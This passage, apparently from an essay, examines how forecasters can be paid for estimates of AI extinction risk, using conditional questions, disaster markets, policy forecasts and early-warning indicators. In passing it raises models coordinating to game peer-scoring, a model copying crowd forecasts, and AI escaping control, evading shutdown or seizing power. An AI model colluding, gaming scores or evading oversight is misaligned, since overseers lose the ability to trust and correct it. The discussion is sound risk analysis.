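Since 2025, much of the new work has involved language models. Money doesn't motivate a model, so researchers use the payment rule as a score, either to compare models or to reward them during training. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses three models. Two of them, the source and the target, each answer a question, and the third predicts the target's answer with and without seeing the source's. The source's answer counts as informative if it improves the prediction. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) scores models on how their answers are related over many questions. It proves that no strategy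 scores higher than honesty when the peer is honest, although a model that consistently swapped "true" and "false" would score equally well. People are very unlikely to coordinate on such a swap, but models that train against each other might learn to do it, so it is worth checking for.

Neither approach solves the problem of shared evidence, which is probably worse among models than among people. Models learn from much of the same text, including the published surveys on extinction, so one model's answer can help to predict another's because both were trained on the same published estimate, such as 5%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a version of this problem in ForecastBench, which scores models on unresolved questions by comparing their forecasts with those of a human crowd. A model that can look up the crowd's forecast can get an excellent score by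 copying it. The paper suggests measuring how much a model improves on the crowd, but on extinction nobody can tell whether a departure from the crowd's forecast is an improvement or an error.

Models could still help test the payment rules before anyone tries them on human experts. An organiser could invent a world with a known risk of catastrophe, give each model a different piece of evidence about it, and train the models under a self-resolving market or a truth serum. The organiser could then give several models the same evidence, or start them with different beliefs, and measure how far this moved the final estimate from the true risk.

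## Asking a different question: conditional and stand-in questions

The payment rules in the last two sections replace the outcome with other people's opinions. An organiser can use real outcomes instead by asking a different question. People will be alive to check whether anyone has built a superhuman AI system by 2030, or whether an AI accident has killed a million people. The organiser then has to infer the chance of extinction from those answers, and at least one step in that inference always rests on opinion.

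### Chains of conditional steps

A conditional question is about one event on the supposition that another occurs. To estimate the chance of extinction, forecasters can break it into steps, give each step a probability on the supposition that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. A trader called jack on Manifold did this with five forecasts from Metaculus, to argue that extinction before 2030 was not absurdly unlikely:

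| Step | Forecast | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds weakly general AI by the start of 2027 | 50% | Anyone |
| Superintelligent AI follows within three years | 48% | Anyone, if the first step happens |
| The transition to superintelligence goes badly | 50% | Survivors, who may disagree |
| An AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people kills at least 95% | 75% | Survivors, if there are any |
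| Humanity dies out after a 95% fall in population | 40% | Survivors, so only if the answer is no |

The five numbers multiply to 3.6%. Yet when Metaculus users directly forecast the chance of extinction by 2100, they put it at 1.4%, even though that question covered another 70 years and extinction from any cause.

An organiser can pay forecasters for the first two steps using an ordinary scoring rule. In an example from Metaculus' *Introducing conditional pairs*, forecasters estimate how likely the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, is to fall if the rival search engine Bing reaches a 5% market share, and how likely it is to fall if Bing doesn't. Metaculus then scores only the forecast for the branch that happened. Forecasters still do best by being honest, as they do when an organiser checks only a random few forecasts. But they have little reason to research a branch that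 will probably never happen.

The last two steps have the same problem as the original question. Someone who forecasts whether a 95% fall in population would lead to extinction can collect only if it doesn't, so their best strategy is to say zero. The total also depends heavily on these steps, and forecasts for the fourth have changed a lot. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) shows it at 45%, with forecasts ranging from 13% to 86%, and a later Metaculus listing shows 22%. Using 22% in jack's chain cuts the result from 3.6% to 1.1%.

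The steps also don't quite fit together. A transition can go badly without killing 10% of people, and the 40% in the last step covers disasters of every kind, including those that pose no further threat to the survivors. jack also treated the steps as independent, and thought this made the estimate much too low.

That could easily be right. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and that each of three bad steps has a 10% chance of happening if AI is easy to control and a 90% chance if it is hard. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three chances gives a 12.5% chance that all three happen. The correct answer is 36.5%, because the steps will usually happen together or not at all.

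### How many steps?

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a chain of conditional questions to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk* gives his estimate as about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% a year later.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith's chain of steps pushed everyone's estimates down because it listed what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. A forecaster could just as well list what has to go right for people to be safe. Someone who gives 50% to each of five steps will put the chance of doom at about 3% if the steps lead to doom, but at about 97% if they lead to survival.

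The underlying problem is that people avoid extreme answers. Over five steps, a worried forecaster who believes the risk is 50% has to average 87% per step, and a sceptic who believes it is one in a million has to average about 6%. If both answer 50% at every step, they both arrive at 3%, which is far below the first forecaster's estimate and about 30,000 times the second's. The organiser can also change the result by choosing the number of steps, since three steps at 50% give 12.5% and ten give 0.1%.

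Splitting extinction into separate routes inflates the total in a different way. A forecaster who dislikes going below 1% and gives that much to each of ten independent ways AI could kill everyone ends up near 10%.

Yudkowsky calls the downward version the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith agrees that it is a danger, but argues that refusing to split a claim up can hide how many things have to be true at once. Both are right, so an organiser should ask for the chain in both directions and for a direct estimate as well. If the three answers disagree, the forecaster has a specific inconsistency to think about.

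### Payment that comes after the danger

Even a question with a clear answer can fail to elicit honest forecasts if forecasters are paid too late. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a warning sign, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control for a week. Suppose also that extinction occurs in 50% of cases with the sign and 5% without it.

| | Survive | Extinct |
|---|---|---|
| Sign appears | 20% | 20% |
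| No sign | 57% | 3% |

People survive in 77 of 100 cases, and the sign appears in 20 of those 77, or 26%. A forecaster who is paid after the danger has passed can spend the money only if people survive. A proper scoring rule therefore gives them an incentive to report a 26% chance of the sign, even though they believe the chance is 40%.

Any calculation that uses the reported probability will also be wrong. An official who combined the reported 26% with the correct conditional risks of 50% and 5% would put the chance of extinction at about 17%, when it is 23% in this example. For protective events, the reported probability is too high instead of too low. If a treaty has a 30% chance and cuts the risk of extinction from 40% to 5%, a forecaster paid late has an incentive to report a 40% chance of the treaty.

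The remedy is to pay people as soon as the answer is known. This works only if the warning sign appears long enough before the danger for them to spend the money.

An organiser could also exploit the distortion by paying one group promptly and a second group only after the danger period. The prompt group should report 40%, or odds of 0.67, and the late group 26%, or odds of 0.35. Dividing the late group's odds by the prompt group's gives 0.53, which is the chance of surviving if the sign appears divided by the chance of surviving if it doesn't. Since the chance of surviving without the sign can't exceed 100%, the forecasters must think extinction is at least 47% likely if the sign appears. This is a rare case where an organiser can learn something about extinction itself by paying forecasters. But it only works if the late group realise that they should say 26%, and most people would probably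 just say 40%. The method would also miss small risks. If extinction followed in 1% of cases with the sign and never without it, the late group should report 39.8%.

### Betting on smaller disasters

Another approach is to ask about a disaster that would leave most people alive. Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* belongs to a series with eight thresholds:

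| Deaths from one AI disaster before 2040 | Price |
|---|---|
| At least 100 | 78% |
| At least 1,000 | 60% |
| At least 10,000 | 36% |
| At least 100,000 | 29% |
| At least 1 million | 25% |
| At least 10 million | 18% |
| At least 100 million | 16% |
| At least 1 billion | 7% |

At the lower thresholds, a correct bet can pay out whether it was for or against a disaster, but the prices are still poor estimates. The 10-million market had only nine traders, and their money stays tied up until 2040 unless the disaster happens first. In a similar series for 2029, described in *probability of ai caused disaster*, the price for at least 10,000 deaths was 56%, higher than the 55% for at least 1,000, even though any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000.

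The rules exclude some of the most likely disasters. The AI must have acted maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement, so an AI that correctly carries out an authorised person's order to kill doesn't count. A trader asked whether it would count if a laboratory used AI to design a virus that then escaped and killed more than 10 million people. The creator hadn't decided, and said it would depend partly on how much the AI had contributed and how careless the staff had been. An extinction question that counts any death that wouldn't have happened without AI covers much more than this series does.

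The top thresholds have a deeper problem, because "at least 1 billion deaths" includes extinction, and nobody can collect on a bet if everyone is dead. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone and a 2% chance that it kills at least 1 billion people but leaves survivors. Their probability for the threshold is 7%. But people survive in only 95% of cases, and YES can pay the trader in only 2%, so they should value YES at 2 divided by 95, or about 2.1 cents. A trader who sees no risk of extinction and a 2.1% chance of the lesser catastrophe should pay the same price.

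Yudkowsky made this point under Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which stood at 5%. He thought that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone, so the market was really about AI killing half a billion people without disrupting Manifold's payments. An organiser should at least ask explicitly about a disaster that kills more than 5% of people and leaves survivors. That makes the answer easier to interpret, but it still doesn't give the probability of extinction.

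### From a million deaths to eight billion

The usual way to supply that step is to assume that larger disasters become rarer at a steady rate. Suppose the chance of a death toll above d is proportional to d^−k. Going from 1% of humanity to all of it multiplies the death toll by 100, so it divides the chance by 100^k, which is 10 if k is 0.5 and 100 if k is 1. A 2% chance of losing at least 1% of humanity would then imply a 0.2% chance of extinction if k is 0.5, and a 0.02% chance if k is 1.

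The Manifold prices fall much more slowly. Between 1 million and 1 billion deaths they go from 25% to 7%, which corresponds to a k of about 0.18. Extending three of the prices to 8 billion deaths gives:

| Starting point | k = 0.18 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of 1 million deaths | 5% | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| 16% chance of 100 million deaths | 7% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 7% chance of 1 billion deaths | 5% | 2.5% | 0.9% |

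The choice of k matters much more than any plausible error in the prices. Even if forecasters got the chance of a million deaths exactly right, an organiser could still report a chance of extinction anywhere from 0.003% to 5% by choosing a different k, and no payment depends on whether that choice is right. Small disasters will eventually show how fast the chance falls between 100 deaths and 10,000, but not whether it keeps falling at that rate up to 8 billion.

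In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt counted 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, an annual rate of about 2%. All were wars, famines or epidemics. Events that kill 10% should happen about a tenth as often, at a rate of about 0.2% a year, so k is about 1.

The fit doesn't hold at the lower end. Steinhardt's curve predicts that disasters killing 0.1% of people happen in 20% of years, but the records show them in only 8%. The gap is partly due to smaller disasters going unrecorded, but it means a forecaster who extrapolated from small disasters would have got the large ones wrong.

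It can't hold at the upper end either. Extended to 100% of humanity, a k of 1 implies a yearly extinction risk of 0.02%, or about 1.5% between now and 2100. A typical species lasts a million years, which implies a yearly risk of only 0.0001%. If humans had faced 200 times that risk throughout their roughly 300,000 years, they would almost certainly have died out long ago. So for the traditional kinds of disaster, the chance must drop more steeply somewhere between 10% and 100% of humanity.

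Anyone who takes k from research on wars should check which exponent the researchers report. Curves fitted to battle deaths have an average exponent of about 1.6, but this usually describes the chance of a war of exactly a given size. The exponent for the chance of a war above that size is one lower, so k is about 0.6. Using 1.6 as k would mean dividing the chance by about 40 instead of 4 for every tenfold increase in deaths. Other curves that fall faster for the largest wars fit the same data about equally well.

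### Would AI disasters follow such a curve?

With a k of 0.6, someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI within ten years at 6% would have to put the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity at about 24%. Many people worried about AI would reject that figure. They expect a superintelligent AI to kill either everyone or nobody, so their two probabilities are nearly equal. A reader of Yudkowsky's comment asked what would make the death toll jump from almost none to everyone.

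Steinhardt's survey of extinct animals suggests an answer, although he doesn't put it this way. Most disasters weaken as their victims become scarce. A pathogen that kills too many of its hosts stops spreading, and predators starve once their prey is rare. Humans were an exception. They could hunt mammoths to extinction because they had plenty of other food. An AI that wanted people out of the way, and could run its own power stations and factories, also need not weaken as people became fewer. It might well try harder to eliminate the last survivors, since they could rebuild.

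On the other hand, many dangerous uses of AI would cause familiar kinds of disaster. If terrorists use a model to design a virus, the virus still has to spread from host to host. If generals give an AI control of their missiles, the number of missiles limits the damage. There is no obvious reason to use a special curve for such cases. A failed attempt by an AI to seize power also seems likely to come before a successful one, and it could kill thousands or millions.

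It makes sense to treat ordinary AI disasters and takeovers separately. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an ordinary disaster that kills at least 1% of humanity, with a k of 1, and a 3% chance of a takeover that kills everyone. The ordinary disasters contribute 0.1% to the risk of extinction and the takeover contributes 3%. Even if markets in smaller disasters got the 10% right, an official would learn nothing from them about the 3%, which is nearly all of the risk.

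Low prices on the smaller disasters are therefore not very reassuring. They are evidence against the claim that AI will cause a series of growing disasters on the way to extinction, but a forecaster who expects a sudden takeover can accept all of those prices and still put the risk of extinction at 30%.

### What will survivors think the risk was?

A third substitute is to pay forecasters according to what people later decide the risk was. *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* is a market whose creator plans to poll philosophers, superforecasters, AI specialists and perhaps superintelligences in 2100. The poll will ask what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. The market stood at 38%.

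The market doesn't reward traders for putting the risk at zero, but it scores them only on how well they predict the poll. This is proxy scoring with a panel made up mostly of people who haven't been born yet, and whether they will be right is a matter of opinion.

One trader expected an enormous hindsight bias, meaning that people who know the outcome will think it was always likely. Another replied that people have estimated the risk of the Cuban Missile Crisis without much hindsight bias. Historians still describe 1962 as a narrow escape, so survivors don't automatically decide that there was never any danger. But nobody knows what the risk really was, so we can't tell whether estimates of it are too low.

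Selection is a separate problem that would affect even experts without ordinary hindsight bias. Suppose the evidence in 2023 leaves two equally likely possibilities. In one, advanced AI is so hard to control that it has an 80% chance of killing everyone, and in the other it has a 2% chance. The right estimate in 2023 is 41%. But 83% of the worlds with survivors are of the safer kind, so experts who judge the danger from their own experience of AI will on average say about 15%. To reach 41%, they would have to set aside most of what they had learned in 77 years.

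Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign* tried to correct for this. Experts in 2100 will describe the chance of survival with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters, alpha and beta, behave roughly like counts of past survivals and extinctions. The estimated chance of survival is alpha / (alpha + beta). The question's creator will subtract one from the experts' alpha because they will have seen one extra survival. If they say 4 and 1, an 80% chance of survival, the corrected figures are 3 and 1, or 75%.

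This is the right correction for experts who have learned only that humanity survived. Real experts will also know whether AI was easy to control, and subtracting one doesn't correct for that. The correction also depends on how sure the experts are. Experts who say 40 and 10 also mean 80%, but subtracting one lowers that only to 79.6%. Only three people had traded.

Loose categories can make a retrospective question even harder to use. In Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?*, traders gave 33% to an "AI winter", 27% to "benign superintelligence" and 17% to an international moratorium. The creator will cancel the market if everyone is dead, which is reasonable because the question is explicitly about survivors. However, the categories are broader than their names suggest. Continued rapid progress without political restraint counts as an AI winter if nobody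 has built superintelligence by then. The creator also later explained that a superintelligence counts as benign even if it is malicious and has killed many people, so long as the species survives. Reading the 27% as the chance of AI going well would therefore be a serious mistake.

### A conditional forecast is not a forecast of what a policy would do

Officials want to know whether a law would reduce the risk, and it is tempting to ask for the chance of extinction with the law and without it. The answers can point the wrong way. Suppose a government is likely to pass a strict AI law only if things look dangerous:

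| | Danger is high (30% chance) | Danger is low (70% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 90% | 10% |
| Risk of extinction without the law | 20% | 1% |
| Risk of extinction with the law | 10% | 0.5% |

The law halves the risk in both cases. Yet an honest forecaster should put the chance of extinction at 8.0% if the law passes and 1.9% if it doesn't, because the law is more likely to pass when the danger is high. Karger and colleagues give a similar example with face masks. A forecaster who is sure that a mask mandate saves lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, since governments impose mandates when many people are dying.

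Conditional markets don't avoid this. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* explains that somebody who buys a contract for 12 cents gets the 12 cents back if the condition fails. If the condition is met, the buyer receives either a dollar or nothing, depending on the outcome. Even if the price gives a perfect conditional probability, it is the probability of the outcome when we see the condition come true, which may differ from the probability when we make it come true. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger Dynomight compares such markets with observational studies, which have the same weakness.

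Metaculus users put the existential risk at 50% if general AI arrives between 2025 and 2030, 29% if it arrives in the 2030s, 12% between 2040 and 2060, and 8% after that. These forecasts are compatible with a deliberate delay helping a lot or hardly at all, so it would be the same mistake to conclude from them that a delay until 2050 would cut the risk by three quarters. AI that arrives late without a deliberate delay may do so because it is hard to build, which could give safety researchers decades of gradual progress to study. A ban that ended in 2050 might instead be followed by a sudden jump.

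Karger and colleagues recommend asking forecasters to suppose that the government adopts the policy immediately and everything else stays the same. In the example above, the answer should be 3.35%. The researchers compare this answer with an ordinary forecast, but note that the ordinary forecast may include some chance of the policy passing anyway, and that an organiser could add a third question that supposes the policy isn't adopted. The third question is well worth asking here, because the answer with the law is only 0.65 percentage points below the ordinary forecast of 4.0%, but 3.35 points below the 6.7% forecast without the law.

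Nobody will observe these imaginary cases, so forecasts made with this wording can't be scored against outcomes. Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring instead. Forecasters may also struggle to imagine a government passing a drastic law for no reason, and start guessing again at what threat prompted the law.

The other remedy is to decide by lottery whether the policy takes effect. Its adoption is then no longer evidence about the danger, so the difference between the two conditional forecasts estimates the policy's effect. A government could promise to use the lottery with a probability of only 5%, decide as usual otherwise, and score only the forecasts for the lottery case. This might be acceptable for choosing which AI companies to inspect first, but a parliament seems unlikely to do it with a law that it thinks could prevent extinction. Even with a lottery, forecasters couldn't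 collect their rewards if everyone died.

Letting the forecasts determine the policy creates an opportunity for fraud. *Carroll Mechanisms* cites a proof that in some such markets a fully informed trader can profit by causing the worse choice. Suppose a government will adopt whichever of two safety rules has the lower forecast risk of a serious accident. Everyone correctly puts the risk under rule A at 10%. The market puts the risk under rule B at 50%, but an insider knows it is really 20%. If she corrects the forecast to 20%, the government chooses A and cancels the bets on B, so she earns nothing. If she pushes the forecast down to 9%, the government chooses B, the more dangerous rule. Her forecast is wrong, but it is closer to the truth than 50% was, so she expects to gain $7.79 on the $100 scale. Preventing this also requires the government to choose at random some of the time.

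### Do the answers agree with each other?

An organiser can check whether a forecaster's answers to linked questions are consistent without knowing any outcome. The chance of an AI catastrophe, multiplied by the chance that such a catastrophe leads to extinction, must equal the chance of both. Extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause, but jack noticed a pair of Manifold markets whose prices implied that it was.

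The Metaculus forecasts are badly inconsistent with each other. Forecasters there gave roughly even odds that general AI would arrive before 2030, and a 50% existential risk if it did. Those two forecasts alone imply a risk of about 25%, but the direct forecast that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people was 2%. Existential risk covers more outcomes, but it would have to be more than ten times as likely to explain the gap. Different people answered the different questions, so perhaps nobody contradicted themselves. To find out, an organiser should ask the same people all the linked questions.

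Most of the systematic testing has used language models. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tried ten checks on questions whose answers later became known. Models that broke the conditional rule less tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. Checking whether the chances of yes and no added up to 100% was much less useful for predicting accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36.

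This suggests that conditional questions could help find skilled forecasters before any outcome is known. But Paleka and colleagues tested only a handful of models, all from 2024, and note that consistency and accuracy probably both improve as models get better overall. Adjusting one model's answers to make them consistent did not reliably improve its forecasts. A model that answers 50% to every question also passes several of the consistency checks.

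Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured inconsistency by the guaranteed profit from betting against a model's answers. One model gave a share price a 40% chance of falling slightly, a 38% chance of rising slightly, and an 82% chance of doing one or the other. Betting against all three answers could make 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the price did. Across 15 models, the more consistent ones were again more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Questions that linked two shares or several days made the models less consistent, and irrelevant details could increase the inconsistency tenfold. Long chains of questions about extinction contain many links and irrelevant details.

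Andrews and Sarkar stress that consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. This is a particular problem for extinction, because someone who says zero to every question about AI killing people is perfectly consistent. Badly designed payments also encourage that answer. A consistency check can therefore expose careless answers, but rewarding consistency would give forecasters one more reason to report zero.

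Direct tests of conditional forecasts by people are scarce. In Metaculus' *Conditional Cup*, which ran for 14 months until the end of 2024, people forecast both branches of about 60 conditional questions. Metaculus announced the winners but does not seem to have published an analysis of the forecasts' accuracy. Even a full analysis could cover only the branch of each question that happened. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared many prompts for models. The only one that made forecasts significantly less accurate, after correction for the number of prompts tested, was written by superforecasters and used conditional odds ratios. Splitting a question into conditional parts may still help people who think carefully about each part, but it does not necessarily make a forecast better.

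## Forecasting early indicators

People can learn something about the risk of extinction well before 2100. Within a few years, for example, they will know whether an AI system has copied itself onto outside computers and evaded shutdown, and the answer should change almost anyone's estimate of the risk. An organiser can use an ordinary scoring rule to pay for forecasts of such early indicators, but it is much harder to pay for an honest account of what they imply about the risk of extinction.

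### How to choose an indicator

An organiser could proceed as follows:

1. List events that will either happen or not happen within a few years.
2. Ask each forecaster for their current estimate of extinction risk, the chance of each event, and what their estimate would become if the event happened.
3. Calculate what their estimate would have to become if the event didn't happen.
4. Keep the events that would change the estimate most on average.
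5. Score forecasts of those events in the usual way, and update the extinction estimate as each answer arrives.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 10%. She gives an indicator a 30% chance of occurring and says it would raise her estimate to 20%. Futures with the indicator contribute 0.3 × 20%, or 6 of her 10 percentage points. The other 4 points must come from the 70% of futures without it, so her estimate has to fall to 4% / 0.7, or 5.7%, if the indicator doesn't occur. She has a 30% chance of moving up by 10 points and a 70% chance of moving down by 4.3, so her expected movement is 6 points, 3 up and 3 down. The expected upward and downward movements are always equal, because a forecaster who expects her estimate to rise on average should already have raised it.

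Frightening events often make poor indicators. If a forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and it would raise her estimate to 60%, she expects her estimate to move by only 1 percentage point on average. An official should still want to know if such an event happens, but a forecast of it is of little use until then.

Counting in percentage points treats a move from 0.1% to 1.1% like a move from 20% to 21%, although the first is an elevenfold increase. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore measures how much of a forecaster's uncertainty an answer would remove. The uncertainty in an estimate p is

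H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is zero when p is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. If c is the chance of the indicator, and p₁ and p₀ are the estimates with and without it, the share of uncertainty removed on average is

1 − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)] / H(p).

An oracle that revealed whether AI would cause extinction would score 100%. The indicator in the example scores 6.7%.

### Interviewing experts about warning signs

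To find good indicators for *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. In interviews of about an hour, each person estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and then named plausible events that would change that estimate substantially. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

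The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event and how its outcome would change their extinction estimates. For comparison, they did the same for ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

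| Question from the interviews | Deadline | Average share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.3% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, movement or a vote | 2030 | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 2030 | 1.7% |
| Developers try to disable a power-seeking AI | 2050 | 1.6% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 2030 | 1.4% |

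The best of the popular questions removed 0.28% of the uncertainty. These questions were a weak comparison, since the people who run forecasting sites don't choose questions for their bearing on extinction. The most informative question in the table resolves in 2050, which is too late to help an official deciding on a law now. The best one for 2030 removes less than 4% of the uncertainty.

The ratings are also unreliable because they come from only eight people, all relatively sceptical about AI risk, who made some of their forecasts in under a minute. The experts cared more than the superforecasters about questions on alignment (whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend), but both groups found questions about concrete harms informative.

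### What would change the other side's mind?

The institute's structured debate on AI risk took place in April and May 2023. The 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics (nine of them superforecasters) looked for indicators on which their disagreement depended. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible indicators. Participants then made forecasts on 33 of the most promising, spending ten minutes on each, and spent about an hour on each of four others.

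The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This included an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Over the eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to recent AI progress.

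The table gives each group's median answers for some of the most informative indicators.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (worried) | Chance (sceptics) | Risk if it happens (worried) | Risk if it happens (sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
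| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains the war question by suggesting that worried participants expected a war to set off a race to build more powerful AI.

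For each camp, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. That makes sense, because a respected colleague who changes her mind has probably seen good evidence. But the question is of little help to officials, because learning in 2030 that the superforecasters had become worried wouldn't tell them why. It also brings back the problems of proxy scoring, because forecasts would be scored against other people's opinions.

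The indicator that would do most to reduce disagreement was the first in the table. It asks whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will reach that conclusion by the end of 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
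| Current risk estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds gives a combined probability of about 22%. Weighting the two gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure and report a reduction of 1.2 points. Either reduction is about 5% of the gap.

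If evaluators did find these abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more than they do now. Their views would move closer only if evaluators didn't find them, because Yael would then worry slightly less. A dramatic warning may therefore not unite the experts, although some sceptics said it would make them much more worried.

There are good reasons why no single indicator did better. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. Seven years of news also provides limited evidence about the 70 years that follow. Finally, Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how participants would react to several surprises at once, and a combination could matter far more than any one surprise.

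### Have people updated as they promised?

Nearly all the short-term questions from the two studies stay open until 2030. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking then whether forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would. Two or more of the indicators from the 2023 debate have already occurred, at least in substance.

One indicator was about AI solving new mathematical problems. The worried group gave this a 10% chance by 2030 and the sceptics 20%. In September 2026 AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward. The other indicator was about AI's skill at forecasting. The worried group gave this a 33% chance and the sceptics 19%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), a model matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark in July 2026.

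The participants had predicted that neither event would change their minds much. Their median estimates given a breakthrough in mathematics were 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics, the same as at the end of the debate. The medians given a breakthrough in forecasting were 26% and 0.2%. The institute doesn't seem to have published new estimates from these 22 people, so we can't yet tell whether the sceptics' estimates have risen that much.

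A check in 2030 of whether forecasters updated as they promised will be hard to interpret, because other events may also have changed their estimates. Someone who promised to move from 0.1% to 0.2% if an indicator occurred might still say 0.1% because a new law had reassured them. An organiser could largely avoid this problem by asking for estimates shortly before and shortly after each indicator resolves. If forecasters regularly move less than they promised, an official should discount the links they gave between the remaining indicators and extinction.

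### Does short-term accuracy show whom to trust?

Early results could also show which forecasters deserve more trust. The 2022 existential-risk tournament is the best test so far, because its participants forecast both short-term events and extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate overall.

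On AI, though, both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
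| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results had a common cause, since language models improved faster than expected at nearly everything. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would wrongly treat the results as independent.

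Suppose an official initially gave equal weight to the experts' 3% for extinction from AI by 2100 and the superforecasters' 0.38%, for an average of 1.7%. If short-term accuracy carried over completely to these long-term forecasts, evidence favoring the experts by 3 to 1 would raise the estimate to about 2.3%. The most generous reading of the evidence, 65 to 1, would raise it to nearly 3%, which is still less than double the initial average.

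On the climate questions, however, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Experts apparently expected faster technological change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better record on AI is a reason to trust them more about the speed of AI progress, but it is little evidence of whether powerful AI would kill everyone.

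The institute found no correlation between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk. This undermines the argument that the most accurate forecasters see little danger, but it doesn't show that skill is irrelevant. A score based on 38 questions, many of them related, depends heavily on luck. If luck accounted for half the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as only about 0.2.

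Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. This is a serious limitation for extinction forecasts, because someone who always predicts survival will be right every time anyone is able to check.

There is also little evidence from elsewhere that forecasting skill extends to long-range questions. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most research on human forecasters covers geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. Experts have beaten simple extrapolation over 25 years on some kinds of question, but they were much less accurate than over short periods.

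The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. More results will help, but if they all depend on how quickly AI improves, they will mostly measure the same thing again.

### The expert panel in 2026

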